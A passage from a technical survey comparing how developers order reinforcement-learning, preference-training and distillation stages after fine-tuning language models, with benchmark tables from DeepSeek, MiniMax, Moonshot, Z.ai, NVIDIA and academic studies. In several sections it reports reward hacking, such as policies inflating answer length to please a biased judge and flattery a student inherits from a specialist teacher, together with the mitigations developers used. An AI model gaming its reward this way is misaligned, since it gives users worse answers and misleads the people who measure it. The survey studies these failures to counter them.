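where q is the share of prompts that a model scores. If learning to write better poems starts to damage the model's algebra, the algebra prompts in later batches should push back. In a sequence of stages nothing pushes back, because the algebra prompts are gone.

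This protection takes little compute under GRPO, because a mastered problem requires some sampling but doesn't affect training until the model starts getting it wrong. If chat training lowers the model's success rate on the problem to 90%, 57% of groups of eight samples will contain both right and wrong answers, and the problem will provide a training signal again.

To save computation, many developers, including NVIDIA, remove problems the model already solves. Moonshot used a better method for Kimi k1.5, tracking the model's success rate on each problem and sampling problems in proportion to their failure rate, so a problem the model began to get wrong would come up more often.

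The joint design is older than R1. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had a single RL stage on code, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. Rules scored whatever a program could check. For questions with a free-form correct answer, a reward model judged whether the reply matched it. For creative writing, the reward model scored the reply based only on the question and the reply itself. DeepSeek trained that model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, which it said reduced reward hacking. For R1, a month later, DeepSeek instead held the preference reward back until the last 400 steps.

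### MiniMax-M1 phases in the judge

MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, used a joint stage to train MiniMax-M1, an open-weight reasoning model from June 2025. The stage began with only rule-checked tasks: about 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 competition coding problems and several thousand software repairs. MiniMax then gradually mixed in about 25,000 general tasks scored by a language model. These general tasks make up about 15% of the prompts, but their share of the training samples may have been different.

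For general tasks without a single right answer, MiniMax's judge compared each reply with a reference reply and scored it −1, 0 or 1. An advantage of this coarse scale is that two replies of about equal quality can tie exactly, so group scoring has no small difference between them to inflate.

The judge's main flaw was a bias toward longer answers. MiniMax first tried to train this out of the judge in advance with more varied and adversarial examples, but found that such fixes often failed once RL was under way. It then monitored the RL run. If answers grew longer and the judge scored them higher, but they did no better at the task, the team stopped to recalibrate the judge. This safeguard is more direct than DeepSeek's step limit because it responds to reward hacking when it appears, but it only catches biases that someone has thought to measure.

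MiniMax made the mix gradual so that the model could broaden without forgetting its checkable skills, and keep improving at them. R1's final stage is similar, except that DeepSeek made the change abruptly and stopped soon after.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot added a preference reward with its next major model, K2, which answered directly, without k1.5's long reasoning. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint RL stage with two groups of tasks. The first covered mathematics, science, logic, code, instruction following, faithfulness to sources and safety. The second covered open-ended requests, for which K2 itself judged the responses.

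For each open-ended prompt, K2 wrote several answers and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Some criteria were general, such as clarity and natural conversation. Others penalised known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Annotators wrote further criteria for particular situations. Before RL, Moonshot had used preference data to fine-tune K2 as the critic for these comparisons, so human preferences still influence how it applies the rubrics.

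A frozen critic would become outdated as the policy changed, the failure Gao and colleagues saw in 2022. Moonshot kept updating K2's critic during the run, using fresh answers to prompts whose answers can be checked. These updates should keep the critic good at spotting errors. It is much less clear whether they also improve its judgment of qualities such as tone, because a mathematics problem can't teach it when a condolence letter is too cold. Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers even where the honest answer is uncertain.

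During K2's RL run, Moonshot also added an imitation term on selected high-quality examples throughout training to limit forgetting. It set a token budget for each kind of task and penalized responses that exceeded it.

### DeepSeek's reason for a single mixed stage

DeepSeek returned to joint training with V3.2 in late 2025. It merged reasoning, agent tasks (in which the model uses tools over many steps) and alignment with human preferences into a single GRPO stage. It used rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks, with extra reward terms for length and for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a language model scored each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. DeepSeek said that using one stage balances the different abilities and avoids the forgetting that comes with training in successive stages.

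The claim is plausible, but DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot did not support it with a published run that used the same data in separate stages. The best relevant evidence, from Ai2, is discouraging. The last training stage of Olmo 3 Think included judge-scored chat, but the 32-billion-parameter model still lost its whole AlpacaEval gain from DPO, so including a kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee that the model stays good at it.

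A drawback of a joint stage is that a learned reward can act for the entire run. The harm this can do depends on q. A hypothetical run of 4,000 steps with 15% model-scored prompts would include as many of those prompts as 600 steps of pure preference training, 50% more than the most that R1 could have had. But the other 85% of each batch would train the policy towards correct answers, so it may not learn to exploit the judge's errors as much as it would in 600 uninterrupted steps. Nobody has published the curve for this case.

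A joint stage also has a single stopping point, although its two rewards may peak at different times. Olmo 3's math performance was still improving at step 2,300, whereas a reward for chat style could well have peaked long before. Reducing q late in the run would help, as would starting the judge late, as MiniMax did, but each change partly restores the sequence that the joint stage was meant to replace.

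### Training specialists and merging them

DeepSeek abandoned the mixed stage after one generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline much like V3.2's, except that on-policy distillation entirely replaced mixed RL. It lists mixed RL and weight averaging among the techniques that often degrade performance, although DeepSeek had adopted the mixed stage to prevent forgetting. The account of V4's post-training gives no scores comparing mixed RL with on-policy distillation.

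V4's recipe starts with separate copies of the model. Each goes through SFT and then GRPO in its own domain, with prompts and rewards chosen for that domain. DeepSeek also trained versions for different levels of reasoning effort, by varying the length penalty and the space allowed for reasoning. More than ten of these specialists then teach a single student. The student writes answers, and training reduces

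Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i),

where wᵢ is the weight on each teacher and the KL divergence is taken over the student's own answers.

The formula permits two rather different kinds of merging. If every teacher scored every prompt, with weights that add up to 1, the best possible student would be a compromise whose probabilities are proportional to

(teacher 1's probability)^w₁ × (teacher 2's probability)^w₂ × …

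If the mathematics teacher gives the first of two possible tokens a 90% probability and an equally weighted chat teacher gives it 20%, the student would settle at 60%, which matches neither teacher. V4 probably avoids this by using one teacher per prompt, since DeepSeek says that the student learns from whichever expert suits the task, and its software sorts the training samples by teacher.

With one teacher, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so extra training can't push the student past that point toward a higher score, as it can with a reward model. A developer can also stop each specialist at its best point, so the mathematics run can continue for as long as it helps without further training on the chat reward. That solves the joint stage's stopping problem, but it doesn't remove reward hacking. If a chat specialist has learned to raise its judge's scores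 through flattery, the student will learn to flatter too.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A method that takes less computation compares them only for the token the student wrote. For example, if the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the exact divergence is 0.51. The single-token method gives a signal of +0.59 when the student writes the first token and −1.61 when it writes the second, so individual signals vary a lot around the right average. DeepSeek says this noise often makes training unstable.

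### How well does merging work?

*MOPD* (2026), a paper on distillation from several teachers, reports results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the electronics company Xiaomi. The merged student matched or beat the corresponding specialist on most benchmarks, which answers the main worry that one network can't hold what several specialists learned separately. The paper doesn't compare distillation with a joint RL stage given the same computing time.

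The same paper reports that the method can become unstable when a teacher and the student come from different starting models. In tests on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, training ran smoothly when they shared a starting model. Their token probabilities were already close, with a divergence of about 0.04 per token. The researchers then replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model whose output differs more from the student's. Training became progressively less stable, and the version that compares only the most probable tokens collapsed at around step 18. With related teachers, that version had performed about as well as the single-token one, so the method of comparison seems to matter mostly when the teacher is unrelated to the student.

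Other developers took up the approach during 2026. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2* merges five experts, one of them for general tasks (*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds a stage of RL with verifiable rewards after SFT, to strengthen the shared model's reasoning before twelve specialists branch off. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the student and all the specialists start from one checkpoint, the condition under which *MOPD* found training to be stable. Each KMed specialist keeps a reward suited to its kind of output, so a reward for open-ended answers is never used to train the specialist for another task.

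### GLM-5 keeps the sequence and repairs it

Z.ai kept rule-checked rewards first when training GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by reasoning RL, agentic RL and general RL, with distillation at the end to recover abilities lost in earlier stages.

The reasoning stage itself mixes mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in roughly equal parts. Judge models or evaluation systems mark each answer pass or fail. Z.ai saw stable gains in all four domains, which is mild support for joint training, although these tasks all reward correctness, so their goals conflict less than those of mathematics and casual conversation. Agentic RL then used checkable work such as software repairs (with more than 10,000 environments), terminal tasks and difficult searches.

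Preferences enter during General RL, which aims first to remove errors and then to improve empathy, natural style and quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play. Z.ai combines rules with two kinds of reward model. Outcome reward models give steady scores but are easier to hack. Generative reward models, which are language models acting as judges, are harder to hack but noisier. Z.ai also added answers by expert human writers, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce wordy and formulaic prose.

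Z.ai acknowledges that optimising for one goal after another can wear away earlier abilities. In the last stage, the final checkpoints from earlier stages become the teachers, and the student practises on prompts from each teacher's own RL data. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likens such a teacher to a memory of a previous stage. The signal for each token is

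log(teacher's probability / student's probability),

which replaces GRPO's advantage. Since it doesn't depend on other answers to the same prompt, one answer per prompt is enough. Reasoning RL used groups of 32 with a batch size of 32, and distillation uses single answers with a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts prompts, each step involves the same number of answers in both stages but covers 32 times as many prompts in distillation.

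GLM-5 therefore still uses a preference reward in its last RL stage, but a distillation stage follows it. The reward's effects can carry through distillation, because the checkpoint from general RL is one of the teachers. Z.ai says the final stage quickly recovers lost skills, but its description of the method includes no scores from before and after, so how much was lost and how much was recovered are unknown.

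### What remains of preference training in the newest models?

DeepSeek-V4 has no preference stage on the merged model, and DeepSeek has dropped conventional reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, it uses rubrics and a generative reward model. The model being trained serves as that reward model, so it both writes the answers and judges them. DeepSeek trains the judging with RL too and says that this gives robust scores from only a small set of human annotations.

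So preferences still influence V4 during specialist training, through the rubrics and those annotations. As with K2's critic, the judge shares its weights with the model it grades, so it improves as that model improves but may also miss the same flaws. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't include how often the judge agrees with people.

Moonshot kept graded rewards in at least one of K2's successors. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends joint RL to text and images together. For open-ended work, Moonshot used generative reward models with several alternative rubrics so that the policy couldn't adapt to just one.

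With Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot switched to training separate experts and merging them. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, outline the sequence as SFT, RL to produce nine experts, and then distillation from all nine. The newsletter post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that there is one expert for each combination of the three domains and three effort levels. These outlines include no separate preference stage. K3 probably still uses a preference reward, most naturally for the three general experts, but this isn't confirmed because the outlines don't specify how Moonshot scored those experts' answers.

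It is even less clear whether MiniMax M4, released in early December 2026, had a preference stage. MiniMax says the model has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active per token. IT之家's *MiniMax 旗舰模型 M4 首发上线 MiniMax Code* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that large-scale RL improved M4's work on long coding tasks. In earlier work on agents, MiniMax strongly emphasized reliable rewards, whether they came from running code or from a judge model that checks evidence. This suggests that M4 also used both checks and judges, but doesn't show in what order.

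## Why did Nemotron-Cascade start with preference RL, and why did its successor change the order?

While other developers were merging their RL stages, a team at NVIDIA split RL into five stages, one per domain, and put preference RL first. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that this stage produced most of their models' gains in competitive programming, even though they had removed mathematics and competitive programming from its prompts. They say it made answers shorter and less repetitive. In March 2026, a team with mostly the same members moved preference RL to the middle of its next recipe and concluded that the best order depends on the model.

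### Five stages, one domain each

The team started from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. SFT on long reasoning, much of it written by a later version of DeepSeek-R1, produced three models: a unified 8B that can reason at length or answer directly, and an 8B and a 14B that always reason. The team then ran five stages of GRPO, with no KL penalty and no prompts from the SFT data.

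| Stage | Prompts | Reward | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference RL | Part of the reward model's own training set | Reward model's score | 12K tokens |
| Instruction following | 100,000, plus a public set | Program checks each instruction | 8K, later 16K for the always-reasoning models |
| Mathematics | 14,000 or 18,000 (the report gives both) | Match with a reference answer | 24K, 32K, then 40K |
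| Competitive programming | 9,800 | 1 if the program passes every test | 44K to 48K |
| Software repair | Bug fixes that the SFT teacher found hard | Similarity to the human fix | 16K |

Preference RL ran for about 800 steps. Instruction following took about 3,000 steps for the unified model and 800 for the other two models, and each phase of mathematics took 100 to 200 steps. With 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, the preference stage scored about 819,000 answers. DeepSeek could have scored at most a quarter as many in R1's 400 preference steps.

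Separate stages let the team choose settings for each domain and keep slow checks apart from fast ones. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but testing one batch of code took 416 seconds even after the team had sped it up. The final stage, software repair, used a language model instead of a strict rule check, so the team did not have to run any code. The model, Kimi-Dev-72B, compared each proposed fix with the human one, and its probability of answering "yes" became the reward.

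### A reward model nine times the size of the policy

The reward model is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with an added output for the score. NVIDIA trained it for one pass on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public sets of human judgments. For the rest, the team gave a stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, so that its answer would be fluent but wrong for the original. They paired that answer with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt, to keep the reward model from simply preferring the stronger model's writing. This is nearly the reverse of Olmo 3's method, which treats the larger model's answer as the better one.

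Preference RL worked better with a larger reward model. The 72B reward model scored 95.2% on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better answer, compared with 92.0% for the 7B one. The team also ran preference RL on an older 7B reasoning model with reward models of each size. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths were much steadier with the 72B model, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ended about 3 points higher.

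Training against the small reward model also tended to collapse. With a KL penalty alone, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. Averaging the loss over answers instead of tokens moved it to step 550, and squashing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 moved it to step 950. The same precautions did not help with the 72B reward model, where the ArenaHard score was 90.0 with them and 91.0 without. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation, and it helps to explain how NVIDIA could run 800 steps when DeepSeek, whose reward model was only as large as its policy, stopped at 400.

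Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RL training unstable, so the team reused prompts from that data. When it left mathematics prompts in, the model's AIME 2025 score fell by 2 points.

### What each stage changed

Wang and colleagues published scores after every training stage. These are the percentages for the unified 8B model. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from software projects.

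| Benchmark | SFT | Preference | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IF-Eval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

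Preference RL added 10.5 of the 14.4 points that the unified model gained on LiveCodeBench, while the programming stage added 4.1. For the 14B model, the two stages added 9.2 and 2.4 points. On AIME 2025, mathematics RL helped more than preference RL. It added 6.7 points to the unified model's score and 1.0 to the 14B's, while preference RL added 2.2 and 0.7.

The models kept most of their gains from preference RL through the later stages. Over the mathematics, code and software-repair stages combined, the unified model's ArenaHard score fell by 0.1 points and the 14B model's by 0.7. Over the whole cascade, the three models lost 2.2 to 4.1 of the 16 to 20 ArenaHard points they had gained, with most of each loss in the instruction-following stage. Olmo 3's 32B model, by contrast, lost its entire chat gain during 2,300 steps of mostly rule-checked RL. NVIDIA's mathematics stage ran for a few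 hundred steps, which may partly explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues offer several reasons why forgetting was mild. In RL the model trains on its own answers, so useful old behaviours keep appearing and being rewarded. The domains also mostly reward the same qualities, such as clarity and accuracy. The team kept the prompts of different stages separate and moved from general skills to specialised ones, so that general training wouldn't overwrite specialised skills. They expect forgetting where two rewards conflict, and the IF-Eval row shows a clear case, in which preference RL cut the score by 20.7 points before the next stage restored it.

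The conflict also ran the other way. In early trials, a reward based on instruction checks alone lowered ArenaHard, because a badly written summary of under 300 words earns full marks for "write a summary within 300 words". For the unified model, the team ran this stage only with reasoning switched off, which interfered less with the preference training and still improved instruction following with reasoning on. For the models that always reason, it combined the two rewards behind a gate like ZAYA1-8B's:

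r = 1 + σ(z) if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails.

Here z is how many standard deviations the reward model's score is above or below the group's average, and σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the instruction gets a reward of 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below, so following the instruction always adds more to the reward than writing well does.

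### The case for cutting verbosity first

Nemotron-Cascade started with preference RL because its SFT models reasoned for too long and repeated themselves. With a limit of 32K tokens, the small and medium SFT models left 15% to 20% of their AIME attempts unfinished, and an unfinished attempt scores nothing. Preference RL shortened the reasoning, especially on easy problems. Mathematics RL then started from a better model, and the team found that it needed far fewer steps.

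Starting with preference RL was meant to remove repetition, not to keep reasoning short permanently. At the end of the mathematics stage, the team raised the limit to 40K tokens, and accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from 30% to 40%. Code RL lengthened the reasoning again. On this view, a developer should remove repetition before using compute for longer answers.

But it isn't obvious that a preference reward shortens reasoning. The reward model scores only the final answer, so it can't penalize long reasoning that precedes a good one. When reasoning hit the 12K limit, however, the team passed the whole unfinished text to the reward model, which usually scored it low because its training data included no such text. Much of the shortening could come from that limit.

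*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA recipe from the same month, supports this suspicion. Its answers quickly grew longer during preference RL, and most of the growth was in reasoning that the reward model never received. The developers had to add a length term much like Kimi k1.5's, and they applied it separately to the reasoning and the final answer.

They also gave a bonus of 0.5 to the answer with the shortest reasoning and to the shortest final answer, provided its quality score was in the top fifth of the group. Verbosity then fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. So preference RL can lengthen or shorten reasoning, depending on how the developer handles length.

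### Nemotron-Cascade 2 moves preferences to the middle

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, applied the approach to a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" but depends on how a model behaves and learns. Their rule of thumb is to look for the order in which domains interfere with each other least, while giving the most important domains thorough training. This is the sequence after SFT:

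| Stage | Steps | Tasks and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 180 | Rule checks alone |
| Multi-domain RL | 70 | 55% multiple-choice science, 30% tool use, 15% structured output |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | Three teachers |
| Preference RL | 25 | Comparisons by a generative reward model |
| Long documents | 30 | A language model judges the answers |
| Competitive programming | 22 | 1 if the program passes every test |
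| Software engineering | 40 to 50, then a separate run | A judge model, then real tests |

Preference RL is now the fourth of seven stages. Its 25 steps, each with 128 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, produce 51,200 answers, a sixteenth of the number in the first cascade. (The report's prose gives the count as about 30 steps.) The stage has a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03, to protect other abilities.

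The successor moved preference training after instruction training mainly because strict instruction training can damage chat quality, according to Yang and colleagues, while their preference training barely affects instruction following. It therefore makes sense to train instruction following as far as it will go and repair chat quality afterwards. The model's IFBench scores support the claim that preference training has little effect on instruction following, with 83.1% after the instruction stage and 82.9% at the end of the whole recipe.

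In the first Nemotron-Cascade, preference RL lowered the IF-Eval score by 20 points, and the team reports that putting instruction following before preferences gave much worse results. The successor's paper attributes the change of order to better SFT data and more complex RL tasks.

A simpler explanation, not discussed in that paper, is that the reward model had changed. The first cascade used a model that outputs only a score, while the second used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which reasons about two answers before scoring them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that a large reward model of this type might be able to respect strict instructions. The second cascade's preference stage was also far shorter and had the KL penalty.

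However, the effect of preference RL on instruction following depends on the settings. When the team ran it with reasoning both on and off, as in the first cascade, instruction following fell too far for the model to recover fully.

### Grouping and repair

The second recipe also no longer gives every domain its own stage. The team trained science questions, tool use and structured output together because none of them hurt the others and their answers take similar amounts of time to generate and check. Long documents kept their own stage because adding other domains to it lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks.

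On-policy distillation restores abilities that the first two stages weakened. The mathematics teacher is the SFT checkpoint, from before any RL. The second teacher is that checkpoint after preference RL, and the third is the best checkpoint from the instruction and multi-domain stages. All three share the student's starting point, which should keep training stable.

In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. The teacher was the SFT checkpoint, so the earlier RL had apparently lowered the score by about two points, and distillation recovered the loss.

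The team also compared distillation with preference RL on ArenaHard v2, which scores technical prompts and creative writing separately.

| Method | Steps | Technical prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference RL | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference RL | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation needed a third of the steps and, with 4 answers per prompt instead of 16, about a twelfth of the answers. These figures exclude the preference RL needed to train the preference teacher. The student had already learned from that teacher before its own preference RL began, which may be why 25 steps were enough. The finished model scores 88.2 on technical prompts and 78.7 on creative writing.

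### Order, shorter answers or a strong start?

Wang and colleagues came close to a fair test of order, which would run the same stages both ways, with equal numbers of steps, and compare the finished models. In an early study, they ran RL on mathematics and code first, then on preferences and instruction following. They later decided that mathematics RL works better from a preference-trained model, but they give no scores for the early version. The two advantages they name, a better starting point and fewer steps, don't show that the finished model is better.

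The final mathematics score may not depend much on the training that comes before the mathematics stage. During development, the team applied its mathematics recipe to five different 8B checkpoints, and all reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. Skipping the instruction stage before mathematics also made little difference. If preference RL mainly saves steps, that is a good practical reason to put it first, but the benefit is in training efficiency rather than the final score.

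To isolate the effect of shorter answers, NVIDIA could have kept the 12K limit and replaced the reward model with a plain penalty for exceeding it. It could also have counted how many of the SFT model's answers hit the 64K limit used in testing. It published neither result. If cut-off answers explain the whole gain on LiveCodeBench, at least 10.5% of the SFT model's attempts must have hit the 64K limit. The experiments on reward-model size, which used a different policy, offer some evidence that brevity isn't the full explanation, because coding scores differed by less than a point between the 7B and 72B reward models even though the smaller one encouraged longer answers.

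Strong SFT explains much of the models' math performance. The 14B model scored 81.1% on AIME 2025 before any RL, compared with 70.4% for Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, and all five RL stages added only 2.2 points. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored about 92% after SFT and 92.4% after all its training. Nemotron 3 Nano, which shares its pretrained base but went through RL in a different order, scores 89.1%. The SFT data accounts for that gap without any effect from RL order.

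SFT can't explain the coding gain in the same way, since the first cascade's SFT models were slightly behind Alibaba's finished models on LiveCodeBench. But SFT may still have made the gain possible. A model that imitates a much larger one's long reasoning could pick up its length without its skill, which would leave preference RL with an unusually large fault to fix. Neither paper reports running the same cascade from both a concise SFT model and a wordy one, which would settle this.

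The claim that no order is universally best has a similar weakness. It rests on two recipes that differ in base model, SFT data, reward model, length of preference training and KL penalty, as well as order. The claim is probably true, but the papers show only that both orders can produce strong models.

### NVIDIA's other team chose differently

NVIDIA's main Nemotron 3 line follows neither cascade. Nemotron 3 Nano trains on a mix of mostly rule-checked tasks all at once, then on preferences, then on the rule-checked tasks again. Its developers found that training on a single environment often caused lasting drops in scores on other benchmarks, nearly the opposite of what the cascade team found. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the family, adds that joint training is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier staged recipes. Its evidence is a plot of scores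 rising during the joint run, which doesn't show how a staged run would have done.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts preference training last, as Llama Nemotron did. It starts with a joint stage, then trains on software engineering separately because those tasks are slow, and then uses preference RL to improve interaction and instruction following. After that, it trains only the part of the network that predicts several tokens ahead, leaving the rest unchanged.

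With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took preference RL out of the main sequence and used it for several rounds of training on a chat specialist. The main model goes through SFT, a joint stage and two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists. The developers had noticed that larger policies exploit the reward model more, especially when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the policy, so they built a new one from Ultra itself. This suggests a limit to the first cascade's results, because a developer can't easily give a 550B policy a reward model nine times its size, as is possible for an 8B policy.

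The timing of preference training still matters within distillation. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA reports that scores on some benchmarks peak within a few steps of distillation and then decline, while chat improves more slowly, so it split distillation into two rounds. The first round, of 30 steps, gives 35% of its prompts to agent tasks, 25% to reasoning and 20% to the preference-trained teacher. The second, of 40 larger steps, drops the agent and reasoning teachers and raises the preference teacher's share to 30%. By these figures, four-fifths of the preference prompts come in the second round.

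To protect earlier gains, the second round trains the student toward a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 0.1%, the blend shrinks the training signal from log(0.001/0.5), or −6.2, to −0.22. A copy of the first-round model also supervises the agent and reasoning prompts, which discourages the student from drifting on them.

| Model | Stages after SFT | Where preference training enters |
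|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Five single-domain stages | First |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Joint, preference, joint | Middle |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Seven stages, one of them distillation | Distillation, then the stage after it |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Joint, software, preference | Last |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Joint, then two rounds of distillation | Through specialist teachers |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | RL, then two rounds of distillation | Through a teacher, mostly in the second round |
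| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Rule-checked RL | No separate stage |

The tension between chat and strict instruction following may have persisted. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores higher than the much larger Ultra on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark (52.7 against 34.3) but lower on IFBench (70.9 against 82.9). The two models differ in too many ways to attribute these gaps to the late emphasis on chat, but both cascade papers describe the same pattern.

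## Has any experiment compared one order with another?

A few research teams have run rule-checked RL and preference RL in both orders from the same starting model. They used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and short training stages, and their results conflict on which order is better. Practical advice is given with more confidence. For example, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) presents SFT, then preference tuning, then RL as the standard pipeline.

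### Why stage tables don't test order

Developers' tables of scores after each stage can't isolate the effect of order, because the prompts, the reward, the number of steps and the starting model all change between stages. For example, Qwen3-32B lost a little coding ability in its last stage, but the cause could have been either the stage's position or its lack of coding problems.

In Amazon's recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model, whether preference RL damaged earlier skills depended on the prompts. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, put this stage last of eight because they consider its reward the easiest to game. They tried several sets of prompts. An unfiltered public set noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, and another set hurt scientific reasoning. With a filtered version of the first set, the other benchmarks they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

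Noise is another problem. When Amazon tested the same SFT model twice on AIME 2025 under the same conditions, the scores differed by 4.6 points, a larger gap than many of the changes in developers' tables.

Chang and colleagues also report that instruction-following RL produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning-RL checkpoint than from the SFT model. Like Ai2's comparison of starting points, this only partly tests the order, because neither team ran the reverse sequence to its end. A stage can produce larger gains when run later without leading to a better final model, since it may also undo more of the earlier training.

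### What a fair test needs

A fair test would at least run the same two stages in both orders, with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, and compare the finished models in both domains. Training a third copy of the model on the mixed prompts for the same total number of steps would show whether separate stages help at all.

The test also needs repeats, because two runs of the same recipe end with different scores. If σ is the standard deviation between such runs and each order has n of them, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

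σ × √(2/n).

With one run per order, the standard error of the difference between orders is 1.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same order. A true difference as large as σ would therefore be indistinguishable from noise. Making that difference twice its standard error takes eight runs of each order, and none of the tests below comes close to that number.

### Both orders on a 4-billion-parameter model

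Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair test of order in *Where and What to Reward?*, although their main experiment varies only the mix of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without SFT, in eight settings. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers, open-ended chat requests, or half-and-half mixtures. The reward came from either a verifier that checks final answers or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was never given the correct answers. Each run used 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of PPO, with 1,024 answers per round.

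Chat training improved mathematics much more than mathematics training improved chat. Training with the reward model on chat prompts raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 71.6% to 79.2%, although only 4.4% of those prompts concerned mathematics. Training with the verifier on mathematics prompts raised it only slightly more, to 79.8%. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, chat training scored 61.2%, while the two verifier-only runs scored 29.9% and 35.1%. Training with the reward model on mathematics prompts scored only 34.3%, so the reward model alone didn't account for the gap.

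This transfer may be specific to base models that haven't been fine-tuned. RL on just 1,000 chat prompts produced more than half of the eventual gain on MATH500, raising the score to 76.4%. This suggests that RL mostly brought out ability the model already had. A model fine-tuned on millions of SFT examples has probably made that easy gain already.

Yin and colleagues then trained with the two rewards one after the other, in both orders, for 60 rounds per stage. The AIME column shows the average score over three years of the exam.

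| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web questions, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then web questions | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Mathematics and chat mixed | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

The first two rows meet the minimum standard for a fair test except for repeats, as do the next two. The mixed run had only half as many rounds as the sequences, so comparing it with them isn't fair.

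Models mostly did better at a skill when it was trained first, which suggests that later training did not simply overwrite earlier training. Mathematics scores were higher when the verifier came first, and AlpacaEval scores were higher when the reward model came first. The only clear exception was ArenaHard in the runs with web questions, where scores were higher when chat was trained last.

Much of this could be noise. The team repeated only one configuration, a mixed one, and its two runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on MATH500 and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. If the sequential runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.6 on AlpacaEval. The differences between the first two rows, 2.8 and 3.4 points, would then be suggestive at best.

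The 10.3-point AlpacaEval gap in the runs with web questions is too large for that explanation, but it has another weakness as evidence. Both chat-first runs started from the same chat-trained model, whose AlpacaEval score had jumped from 45.1% to 61.2% in the last third of its training. If that training happened to stop when the score was unusually high, both runs started with the same chance advantage.

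More repeats would have taken little compute. Each stage took 20 to 27 GPU-hours, so five runs of each order with one set of checked prompts would have taken at most 540 GPU-hours, or about three days on the team's eight-GPU machine.

### Two models, opposite answers

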